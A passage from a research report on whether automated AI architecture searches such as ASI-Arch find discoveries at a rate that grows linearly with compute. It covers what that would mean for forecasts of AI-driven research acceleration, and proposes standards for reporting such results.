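Researchers would need to vary both the architecture family and the model that proposes designs to separate their effects on the fitted numbers. They could run ASI-Arch on DeltaNet, GLA, Mamba2 and HGRN2, using each family's standard design as its baseline and testing two proposer models on every family. They would keep model size, training text, the literature library and the novelty check the same. They would also verify every candidate above a score fixed in advance, so that their choices about what to retest could not make the count of discoveries look more linear.

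Three runs of 1,773 experiments per combination would total 24 runs. At ASI-Arch's hit rate, each combination would yield about 315 discoveries. A power-law exponent b estimated from n independent discoveries has a standard error of roughly b/√n, or about 0.06 here, which is small enough to distinguish exponents of 1 and 0.8 about 80% of the time. The runs would need to be longer if discoveries cluster or a family has a much lower hit rate.

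The researchers could then fit three versions of the law: a single curve for all families, a shared exponent with a separate slope for each family, and a separate exponent for each family. They would fit each version to three families and the first 200 experiments on the fourth, then forecast the rest of the fourth family's run. They would repeat this with each family held out in turn and compare the forecasts with those from a saturating curve.

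If one curve forecast every family well, Rovai's advice would be unnecessary for this kind of search. If a shared exponent with a separate slope for each family forecast best, short pilot runs would be enough for forecasting. If the constants varied more between proposer models than between families, researchers would need to label them with the proposer model as well as the family.

Oved and colleagues used the logs of their 40 runs per method and task to calculate what shorter or fewer runs would have found, without any new searches, and to estimate how often a partial budget would rank the methods wrongly. The same approach could show how often a pilot of a given length leads to the wrong growth curve.

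The main obstacle is the compute required. ASI-Arch's small-model stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, so 24 such runs would take about 240,000, before any retesting. With Wijaya's five-minute experiments, the same number of trials would take only about 3,500 GPU-hours. Five-minute results are a rough guide to longer training, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between five-minute and two-hour results for 20 architectures on molecules. They would be good enough to test whether the number of discoveries grows the same way in different settings, as long as the researchers defined a discovery by the five-minute test. Wijaya has also released the logs of all 3,106 experiments, so researchers could start by counting how many designs beat the starting one on each kind of data, and when.

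## What would linear growth mean for forecasts of AI progress?

If ASI-Arch's linear trend held everywhere, doubling the compute for a search would double its discoveries. For AI progress to double as well, later discoveries would have to be as valuable as earlier ones, and their gains would have to add together and carry over to the largest models. Linear attention would also have to be typical of AI research as a whole. ASI-Arch's results contradict the assumption that gains add together, and there is little evidence for the other assumptions.

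### Where a speed-up would come from

If discoveries grow linearly with compute, a search that uses the same compute every year makes the same number of discoveries every year. That number rises only if compute grows or if a better proposer model yields more discoveries per unit of compute.

Suppose the compute used for a search has been growing 2.5-fold a year for long enough that cumulative compute grows at the same rate. The table shows new discoveries per year under three growth curves, each set to give 100 in the first year.

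| Year | Linear | Power law, b = 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 | 158 | 100 |
| 3 | 625 | 250 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,563 | 395 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 625 | 100 |

Under the logarithmic curve, the search needs exponentially growing compute just to keep the number of finds each year constant. If the sixth year's compute budget were the same as the fifth's, the search would make 3,906 finds again under the linear curve, but about 450 under the power law and about 51 under the logarithmic curve.

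### How much is each find worth?

A discovery count treats small and large improvements equally, so it can grow much faster than the value of the discoveries. Software security may be an example. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation group METR, includes figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Reported vulnerabilities rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. If exploitation is a rough sign of importance, the share of important finds fell by about a quarter. The gap may narrow, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Exploitation is also an imperfect measure of importance, because it misses valuable finds that developers fix before anyone exploits them.

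The same note tracks seven public records of algorithmic efficiency and finds no clear acceleration in any of them. One is nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. AI laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries secret, so progress inside the laboratories could be accelerating without showing up in the public records.

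Counts of lines of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Gains that do not add together

The gains from ASI-Arch's 105 discoveries don't add together, because each design replaces the whole attention layer. The median discovery beat Gated DeltaNet by 1.44 points, so the sum of all 105 gains would be roughly 150 points, on a test average that started at 42 and cannot exceed 100. Many of the designs are also variants of gating and routing, so a layer that uses one probably already has much of the benefit of the next. A developer using the discoveries would get the gain from the best design, plus whatever combining it with others could add.

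In the Dublin experiment, the gains did add together, because each change built on the last. But one early idea produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, so the number of successes was a poor measure of progress there too.

Even gains that add together can run into limits elsewhere in the system. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example in which training depends on two processes whose compute costs add:

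1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 2, A is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to only 1.8, and no further improvement to that process can raise A above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast for a while and then stalls until the other process improves. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making trained models run more efficiently, and less with architectures, where checking takes more.

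### From small models to frontier research

ASI-Arch's largest test models had 1.3 billion parameters, and its discoveries already led by less at that size than at smaller ones. A search on small models may also miss ideas that pay off only in large ones. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for pretraining, the main stage of training, by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

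Larger tests would also change the worked example. Suppose a design counts as a discovery only if it passes a test that uses a fixed fraction of the compute of a frontier training run. If the compute of frontier runs grows 2.5-fold a year, as the search's compute does, the search can run the same number of tests every year. Total discoveries would still grow linearly with the number of experiments, but the number of discoveries per year would stay at 100.

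Architecture is also only one part of AI research. ASI-Arch kept the training text fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. They also warn that AI could become much better at improving algorithms with clear, measurable goals while making slower progress on abilities that matter more to the wider economy.

### The research production function

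Economists and AI forecasters usually describe research with a production function, a formula for how quickly a technology improves given the effort that goes into it and how advanced it already is. Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how little compute it needs to reach a given level of ability. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. The exponent λ measures the return to adding researchers who work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 0, a fixed research workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the yearly improvement is the same absolute amount, so the percentage shrinks.

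Now suppose AI does all the research and E grows in proportion to A, because better software allows the same chips to run more or better automated researchers. Whether the growth rate of A rises or falls over time then depends on the ratio λ/β, which forecasters call r. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

A discovery-scaling law would apply to the left-hand side, dA/dt, which is the number of discoveries per year multiplied by the average improvement from each. The power law is N = a·C^b, where C is the total compute used so far. If E is compute per year, differentiating gives a discovery rate proportional to E·C^(b−1). Since C is proportional to N^(1/b), the rate is also proportional to E·N^(1−1/b).

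If every discovery adds the same amount to A, and A is measured from zero, then A is proportional to N. This gives the research production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/b, so r equals b. A perfectly linear law (b = 1) would therefore put r at 1, the border between slowing and accelerating progress. If b were 0.8, progress would slow unless people kept adding compute.

If every discovery instead improves A by the same percentage, a linear law gives β = 0, and any feedback from better software to more research would make progress accelerate. The discovery count is the same straight line in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which one applies.

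### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In most fields where economists have measured it, β is well above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that sustaining the regular doubling of computer-chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across industries, products and firms.

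A linear discovery count would be consistent with this. If A starts at 10 and each discovery adds 1, the first ten discoveries double it and the next ten raise it by only 50%. The count still grows linearly, but the same percentage improvement takes more and more discoveries.

Estimates for software are less clear. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates a return to research of 0.825 in computer chess, the software field with the best data, which would mean slowing progress. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1.

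Using the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would increase the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. This λ is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some work. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from rapidly growing compute, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge would make r too high. They also give reasons r could be too low, such as the omission of improvements made after pretraining.

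### Would scarce compute hold back automated research?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If laboratories automated research but had no additional chips, millions of automated researchers might have to wait for experiments. Economists model this with a formula that combines compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L:

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the resulting research effort, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the benefit of adding more of the other. Tom Davidson uses ρ = −0.2 as an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and R approaches (½)^(−5)·K, which is 32 times its starting value if K and L both start at 1. Davidson gives the limit as about 30.

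ASI-Arch's results imply a similar limit. About 6% of its experiments led to discoveries, so even a perfect proposer model could raise the number of discoveries at most about 17-fold with the same number of experiments. Such a model could speed up progress further by finding larger improvements or designing tests that need less compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether compute and research labour are complements. The answer depended on how they measured compute. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if the two were complements, laboratories should have shifted their budgets towards researchers. They did not, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But an experiment at the scale of the latest models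 has become more expensive, and laboratories have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that the two are complements.

The strongest argument that compute will be a bottleneck is that small experiments reveal too little about large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if many innovations help only at scale, software may not improve quickly without larger training runs, though it calls the evidence shaky. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs. ASI-Arch's results give this argument some support, since its best small design fell below the median after retraining at a larger size.

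However, researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers could improve those methods. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and some algorithmic advances need no experiments. Davidson concludes that there is a good chance compute will not slow an explosion until its late stages. Even if compute limited the speedup to 30-fold, a year of software progress could happen in 12 days. The importance of compute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. A discovery loop could measure this by retesting a random sample of its candidates at several sizes.

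### What forecasters use instead

None of the main forecasting models in this debate bases its rate of progress on a discovery-scaling law. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses historical returns to software research (r of about 1.25). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that research labour grows in proportion to software quality while compute for experiments stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the possible shortage of experimental compute to future research.

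Surveys of forecasters don't use discovery counts either. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it. The median probability given for this happening by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

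Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much a better model speeds up research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without more human labour or training compute if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if Anthropic's engineers were right that Claude had made them four times as productive, the gain would be only 9% per point, though this figure appears to be rising. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues more sceptically that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

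Newer evidence suggests faster progress. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

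METR's estimate is about how quickly models improve, so it could be right whether or not discoveries grow linearly. Cunningham and colleagues say it is hard to find a metric for how much AI can discover on its own, but discovery loops could supply one. Researchers could run the same search with a series of increasingly capable proposer models, give each the same compute for experiments, and measure the total improvement after combining the discoveries. The increase in that total per point of ability would be more informative for forecasters than the slope of any one model's discovery count.

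## How should a discovery-scaling result be reported?

Whether discoveries appear to grow linearly with compute depends on what researchers count as a discovery, which candidates they retest, what compute they include and which curves they compare. Others need to know all four to check the result or use it in a forecast. Much of a reporting standard can come from two older fields, neural scaling-law fitting and architecture search, where researchers found serious gaps in their own reporting and wrote checklists to close them.

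### Lessons from training curves

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. They concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. In one of their three methods, they fitted a formula with five constants to the models' losses.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat that fit using 240 data points recovered from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. They got significantly different constants. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The original paper had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably worsened the fit. The early stop also made the published confidence intervals far too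 narrow. One ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Chinchilla's main advice holds after the correction. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust. But a published table of the losses would have made the mistake much easier to find.

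Scaling-law research is often reported incompletely. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Of these, 45 gave a law with numbers, but only 28 described the curve fitting and 19 provided analysis code. The survey's reporting checklist covers the form of the equation, the training setup, the data collection method and the fitting procedure.

Small choices in any of these can change the conclusion. For example, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing training text more slowly than model size, partly because they left some parameters out of their count.

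A paper that reports discovery counts needs to explain more of its method than one that reports loss. Every trained model has a loss, but whether a candidate counts as a discovery depends on the threshold researchers set, which candidates they retest and how they treat duplicates.

### Lessons from architecture search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) examined 12 papers from leading conferences and found that none was exactly reproducible. Some released no code, and the rest released code without the random seeds, which fix a program's random choices. Ten of the 12 reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single search.

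Li and Talwalkar also tested a simple alternative, random search that stops weak candidates early. It reached an error of 2.85% on the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method. The two performed almost equally well on a language task. DARTS still did better than this random search, so some of the more complex methods improved results, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

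In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) provided a checklist to address such problems. They asked researchers to release their code, repeat each search with different seeds, plot performance against compute and compare every method with random search. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* still urged authors to attach that checklist to their papers.

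Researchers haven't fully adopted these habits for searches driven by language models. ASI-Arch's revised paper compares the system with another evolutionary program but not with random search. Yet Gideoni and colleagues found in 2026 that simple sampling often matched a more elaborate loop. Researchers can easily ignore a voluntary checklist, so conferences would probably have to require one.

### Defining a discovery

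The definition of a discovery should name the baseline, the tests, the model size, the amount of training and the margin by which a candidate must beat the baseline. The margin greatly changes the count for ASI-Arch. Of the 105 designs that Xu and colleagues list, 82 beat Gated DeltaNet's average test score at 340 million parameters by at least 1 point, 45 by at least 1.5 points and 7 by at least 2.

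Researchers should set the margin before the search begins, because afterwards they could choose whichever one gives the straightest line. A good basis for it is how much the baseline's score varies across several training runs. They should also report the count at one or two other margins, since a line that is straight at a low margin may bend at a higher one.

The baseline and the candidates must be trained the same way. Otherwise, a candidate could pass because of its training settings even if its architecture were no better. Lindauer and Hutter cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which better training techniques together added 3% to test accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1%.

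### Following every candidate

The most useful thing to publish is a log with one row for each attempt. It should record each attempt's time, compute and score, whether researchers retested it, and what the retest found. Anyone could then redraw the curve with a different threshold for what counts as a discovery, or plot discoveries against compute instead of the number of experiments.

The log should record every proposal, including those that never reach training, since rejections may rise as ideas run out. ASI-Arch's main search ran 1,773 experiments. If these were all usable designs, and the search had the 37.4% success rate of the later comparison with OpenEvolve, it would have made about 4,700 attempts. The real number may be quite different because the main search used different proposer models.

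The rule for choosing which candidates to retest matters even more, because retesting at a steady pace can by itself make the plot of discoveries against compute straighter. The simplest rule is to retest every candidate above a score fixed in advance. If that takes too much compute, researchers can retest a random sample of the eligible candidates from each batch and estimate how many of the others would have passed.

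A report should also give two counts of successful designs, one of all of them and one after merging duplicates, and state the measure used to identify duplicates.

Merging near-copies also affects the estimated uncertainty. With 105 independent discoveries, the standard error on a power-law exponent near 1 is about 0.10. If the discoveries arrived in groups of three near-copies, there would be only 35 independent events and the standard error would be about 0.17. An analysis that counted each copy as independent would therefore substantially understate the uncertainty.

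### Counting all the compute

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what an automated search used. Four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The agents started with a model of about 4 billion parameters and chose their own data and methods.

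Training took 54% of the available GPU-hours, evaluation took 22%, generating text for further training took 17%, and the remaining 7% was idle. A report that counted only training would have omitted more than two-fifths of the GPU time that jobs used. Of the 500 jobs the agents started, 26 failed, and interruptions destroyed another 23 GPU-hours of work. These losses were small, but they could be much larger in a search that often produces faulty code.

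A GPU-hour can mean an hour in which a GPU was available, occupied by a job, or computing. The campaign had 3,315 GPU-hours available, and jobs occupied 3,086 of them. The GPUs were computing for about 75% of the available time, or roughly 2,490 hours. Discoveries per GPU-hour would be a third higher using computing time than using available time, so a report must state which measure it uses.

At a rental price of $3.49 per hour, the occupied GPU-hours cost about $10,800. The language-model calls that the agents used to read results and plan experiments cost $1,074, or 9% of the total of about $11,800. That total covers one campaign and excludes earlier ones, which Zhou and colleagues used to improve the agents' tools. Such development work should be reported separately, because another group might have to repeat it.

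Zhou and colleagues also plot the best score against money spent, much as Lindauer and Hutter recommended. The average score on six tasks rose from about 16 to about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400. The final model, first tested after the team had spent about $10,300, scored 66.1. The first 34 points cost about $32 each, the next ten about $130 each and the last six about $1,300 each. A plot against hours would also show the slowdown, but would be harder to compare with a search that used a different number of GPUs.

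The share of GPU time that goes to useful work can distort a discovery curve. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions with known answers, such as which of nine training methods to adopt. Of the agents' GPU time, 52% went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and 26% was idle. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 trained all nine methods to the end, although eight had failed the stated test within half an hour. The run took 19 hours, compared with four for a careful schedule, even though the GPUs were busy 93% of the time.

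Pakhomov and colleagues deliberately kept tasks on which agents wasted time, so these shares are not typical of research in general. ASI-Arch also leaves less to its agents' judgement, because its software trains each small model for a fixed number of steps. But waste matters in any search whose agents schedule their own experiments. If the useful share of GPU time fell from 60% to 45% during a run, discoveries per GPU-hour would fall by a quarter even if the ideas stayed just as good.

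A report should include the cost of model calls because it varies so much. In the run with nine training methods, the tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. But when GPT-6 Astra used a planning program that Pakhomov and colleagues had built to reduce waste, the tokens for a single run could cost more than $180. In a search for short programs, tokens may account for most of the compute.

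A report should give GPU-hours and tokens for each batch, with separate figures for failed runs, evaluation and retests. Readers could then see whether a bend in the curve came from worse ideas, experiments that used more compute, or poor scheduling.

### Repeating the search and testing a control

Researchers can retrain a single design or repeat the whole search. Retraining a design with a new seed shows whether its score was lucky. The Athanor agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was only 0.4 points, but many of ASI-Arch's discoveries differ in score by less than that. A discovery should have to pass a new evaluation, separate from the one used to select it.

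Repeating the whole search shows whether the discovery rate depends on luck. If ASI-Arch's experiments succeeded independently at a constant rate, two complete runs would typically differ by about 14 discoveries. Totals as far apart as 105 and 150 would suggest that early finds had sent the searches in different directions. A forecast from either run alone would then greatly understate the uncertainty.

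A search without feedback can also produce a straight line, so any claim that feedback matters needs a control. Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random sampling, which returns one random architecture, from random search, which tests many and keeps the best. For a discovery loop, the closest equivalent to random search is to run the same proposer model with the same instructions and library of papers, but without access to earlier results.

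The control can be shorter than the main search if it is only used to compare average hit rates. If the control's true hit rate were half of ASI-Arch's 5.9%, a 500-experiment control would detect the difference about 80% of the time. Testing whether the two curves bend differently would take a control as long as the search itself.

### Comparing curves and making a forecast

A report should fit at least a straight line, a power law and a saturating curve to the number of discoveries in each batch, and compare the fits. R² alone is not enough to choose between them. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives the same warning for a different use of power laws, which is to describe how often values of different sizes occur.

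For each curve, the report should also give the range of constants that fit nearly as well as the best ones. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how wide this range can be for neural scaling laws. They applied the standard fitting method to four existing sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146.

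Some of that disagreement arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the possible constants into regions, discards those that cannot contain a near-best fit, and calculates the highest and lowest forecasts from the rest. For a discovery curve with only two or three constants, trying a fine grid of values would probably be enough.

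Even without these complications, the range is wide for a run of ASI-Arch's size. If 105 independent discoveries gave a best estimate of 1 for the exponent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. Ten times as many experiments would then yield from about 660 to 1,660 discoveries, if a power law is the right curve.

The report should also include a held-out forecast, because the curve that best fits a whole run may not be the best at predicting it, as Rovai's long runs showed. *SLDBench v2* scores each law an AI agent proposes against hidden results from larger experiments, and reports the cost of the evidence alongside the law's accuracy. A research group could do something similar by publishing its forecast halfway through a run and then continuing the run.

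One run may still be too short for the held-out test to give a clear result. Suppose the true exponent is 0.8, and a search finds 60 designs in the first half and 45 in the second. A straight line fitted to the first half would predict 60 more, with a standard deviation of about 11, so finding 45 would not be surprising even if growth were linear. Three such runs would give much stronger evidence against linear growth, with 135 discoveries against a prediction of 180, a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations.

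### Stating the setting and the range

The fitted constants may hold only for the baseline, model size, starting literature and proposer model used to measure them, so a report should list all four beside the constants. It should also give the proposer model's exact version and settings, because the provider may later change or withdraw the model.

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond the data used to fit it. A discovery report should therefore state the range it covers and label anything beyond that as a forecast. ASI-Arch's line covers 1,773 experiments, but the pool of parent designs did not change until the 200th. From there the number of experiments grew about ninefold, a far smaller range than Kaplan and colleagues covered.

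### The template filled in for ASI-Arch

The table applies these requirements to ASI-Arch, using the revised paper, its first version and the later paper by Xu, Mi and colleagues.

| Item | What the papers state | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and bar | A design that beats DeltaNet at 340 million parameters after a billion tokens | The required margin, and whether it applies to loss, test score or both |
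| Attempts before training | Checks for novelty and faulty code | Number of proposals rejected |
| Funnel | 1,773 experiments, 1,350 passes, about 150 retests, 105 discoveries | Why the first version gave about 400 retests |
| Retest rule | Selection from designs that beat DeltaNet | How the group chose 150 of 1,350, and how many came from each batch |
| Duplicates | Similar designs with the same name on separate rows | Number of distinct designs |
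| Compute | About 10,000 GPU-hours for the small models and 20,000 in total | Model calls and failed runs |
| Timing | A plot of the running count | Experiment number of each discovery |
| Repeated runs | Two reruns with 120 results each, tracking the best score | Discovery counts for the reruns |
| Control | A comparison with OpenEvolve over 120 attempts | A search with the same models and library but no feedback |
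| Curve | "Near-linear" growth | Slope, interval and rival curves |
| Held-out forecast | None | A test of whether early results predict later ones |
| Setting | Baselines, model sizes, training text, library and proposer models | Why DeltaNet has two different losses at the small size |
| Range | 1,773 experiments | How far the line should hold beyond them |
| Code and records | Release of the framework and all 105 designs | Whether the release includes records of the other 1,668 trials |

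The papers describe the setting well, and the code should help other groups run similar searches. Most of the gaps are in the evidence for the straight line. Since the system stores every completed experiment, Xu and colleagues could probably add the timing of each discovery, the number of retests per batch, fits of rival curves and a held-out forecast without training another model. A control and full-length repeats would need new experiments.

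### Wording the claim

The published evidence supports a claim along these lines:

> One search ran 1,773 experiments with o3 and GPT-4.1 as proposer models. Over those experiments, the number of linear-attention designs that beat DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, after a billion tokens of training, rose roughly linearly to 105. The researchers retested only about 150 of 1,350 eligible designs and did not test other curves or a search without feedback.

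This is much less quotable than a "scaling law for scientific discovery", but a forecaster can see from it what the number refers to and which checks are missing. A shorter version for an abstract could drop the model names and training details, but it should still mention the single run, the number of experiments and the partial retesting, because these limit what readers can infer from the line.

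With three complete runs and a control, the group could add a second sentence: "A power law fitted to all three runs has an exponent of 0.97 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.08), and the same models without feedback made discoveries at half the rate." These results are invented, but the interval is about as wide as 315 independent discoveries would give. The claim would still apply only to linear attention and those proposer models.

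### What the standard would cost

ASI-Arch's 20,000 GPU-hours would cost about $70,000 at the rental price Zhou and colleagues used. Two more full runs would add $140,000, and a control of 500 experiments about $20,000. Few university groups could pay that to put error bars on one curve. For the same reason, Lindauer and Hutter recommended in 2019 doing several runs only where the budget allows.

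Some useful checks need no new training. If the ASI-Arch group doesn't release the timing data, someone could try to extract it from the published plot, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for Chinchilla. That might recover the approximate positions of most of the 105 discoveries, enough to estimate an exponent, but it wouldn't show which candidates the group had retested.

About 1,200 eligible designs were never retested, and retraining a random sample of 50 could largely answer the question about retesting. This would take about 1,250 GPU-hours, at the 25 per design given in the paper's first version. If half passed, the search probably found about 600 more designs that met the bar, with a standard error of about 85. Drawing the sample equally from the early and late parts of the run would also give a rough idea of whether the pass rate changed. The retests and the 500-experiment control together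 would take about a third of the original run's compute.

Smaller models would make it practical to repeat the full search. With five-minute training runs like Wijaya's, three complete searches and an equally long control would take about 600 GPU-hours. They would show whether repeated searches also produce a straight line and whether feedback changes its slope, but the findings would apply only to designs that do well after five minutes of training.

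Lindauer and Hutter recommended another substitute, benchmarks that store precomputed results for architectures. NAS-Bench-101, for example, covers about 423,000 designs, so a search can look up each result instead of training a network. Researchers could run hundreds of searches this way and test how well different curves predict their results. However, ASI-Arch's proposer models write free-form code, and most of their designs would not be in any table. A language model may also have seen the published results during training, which would make the search look better than it is.

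Replaying recorded experiments is similarly limited because it cannot score a design that nobody has trained. Pakhomov and colleagues built a simulated GPU that returns the stored results of real training runs at their original speed, which let them test agents hundreds of times without a real GPU. This works well for studying how agents schedule experiments.

Short runs also can't fully replace long ones. In *SLDBench v2*, agents that received all the available results produced laws with a median R² of 0.72 to 0.75 on larger experiments. When they had to choose and pay for each result, they favoured cheap experiments, and the median fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Claude Opus 5.5 did best although it typically spent only 4% of what all the experiments would have cost, so a small budget doesn't fully explain the drop. When the formula was fixed, choosing experiments across the whole range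 of costs worked better than buying the cheapest ones in every group.

Researchers could split a discovery loop's budget between one long run and several shorter ones. The short runs would measure how much the early discovery rate varies, and the long run would show whether that rate later falls. Two of ASI-Arch's existing reruns could serve as short runs if the group retested the designs from those reruns and published the counts.

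The requirements should also depend on the claim. A group that only presents new architectures needs a clear threshold for what counts as a discovery, equal training for the baseline, and a fresh evaluation of each winner. If it also claims that the search learns from experience, it needs a control. Only a claim about how discoveries will grow with more compute requires the full standard, including repeated runs and a held-out forecast. Every group should release its log of attempts, whatever it claims, because publishing the log takes almost no effort.
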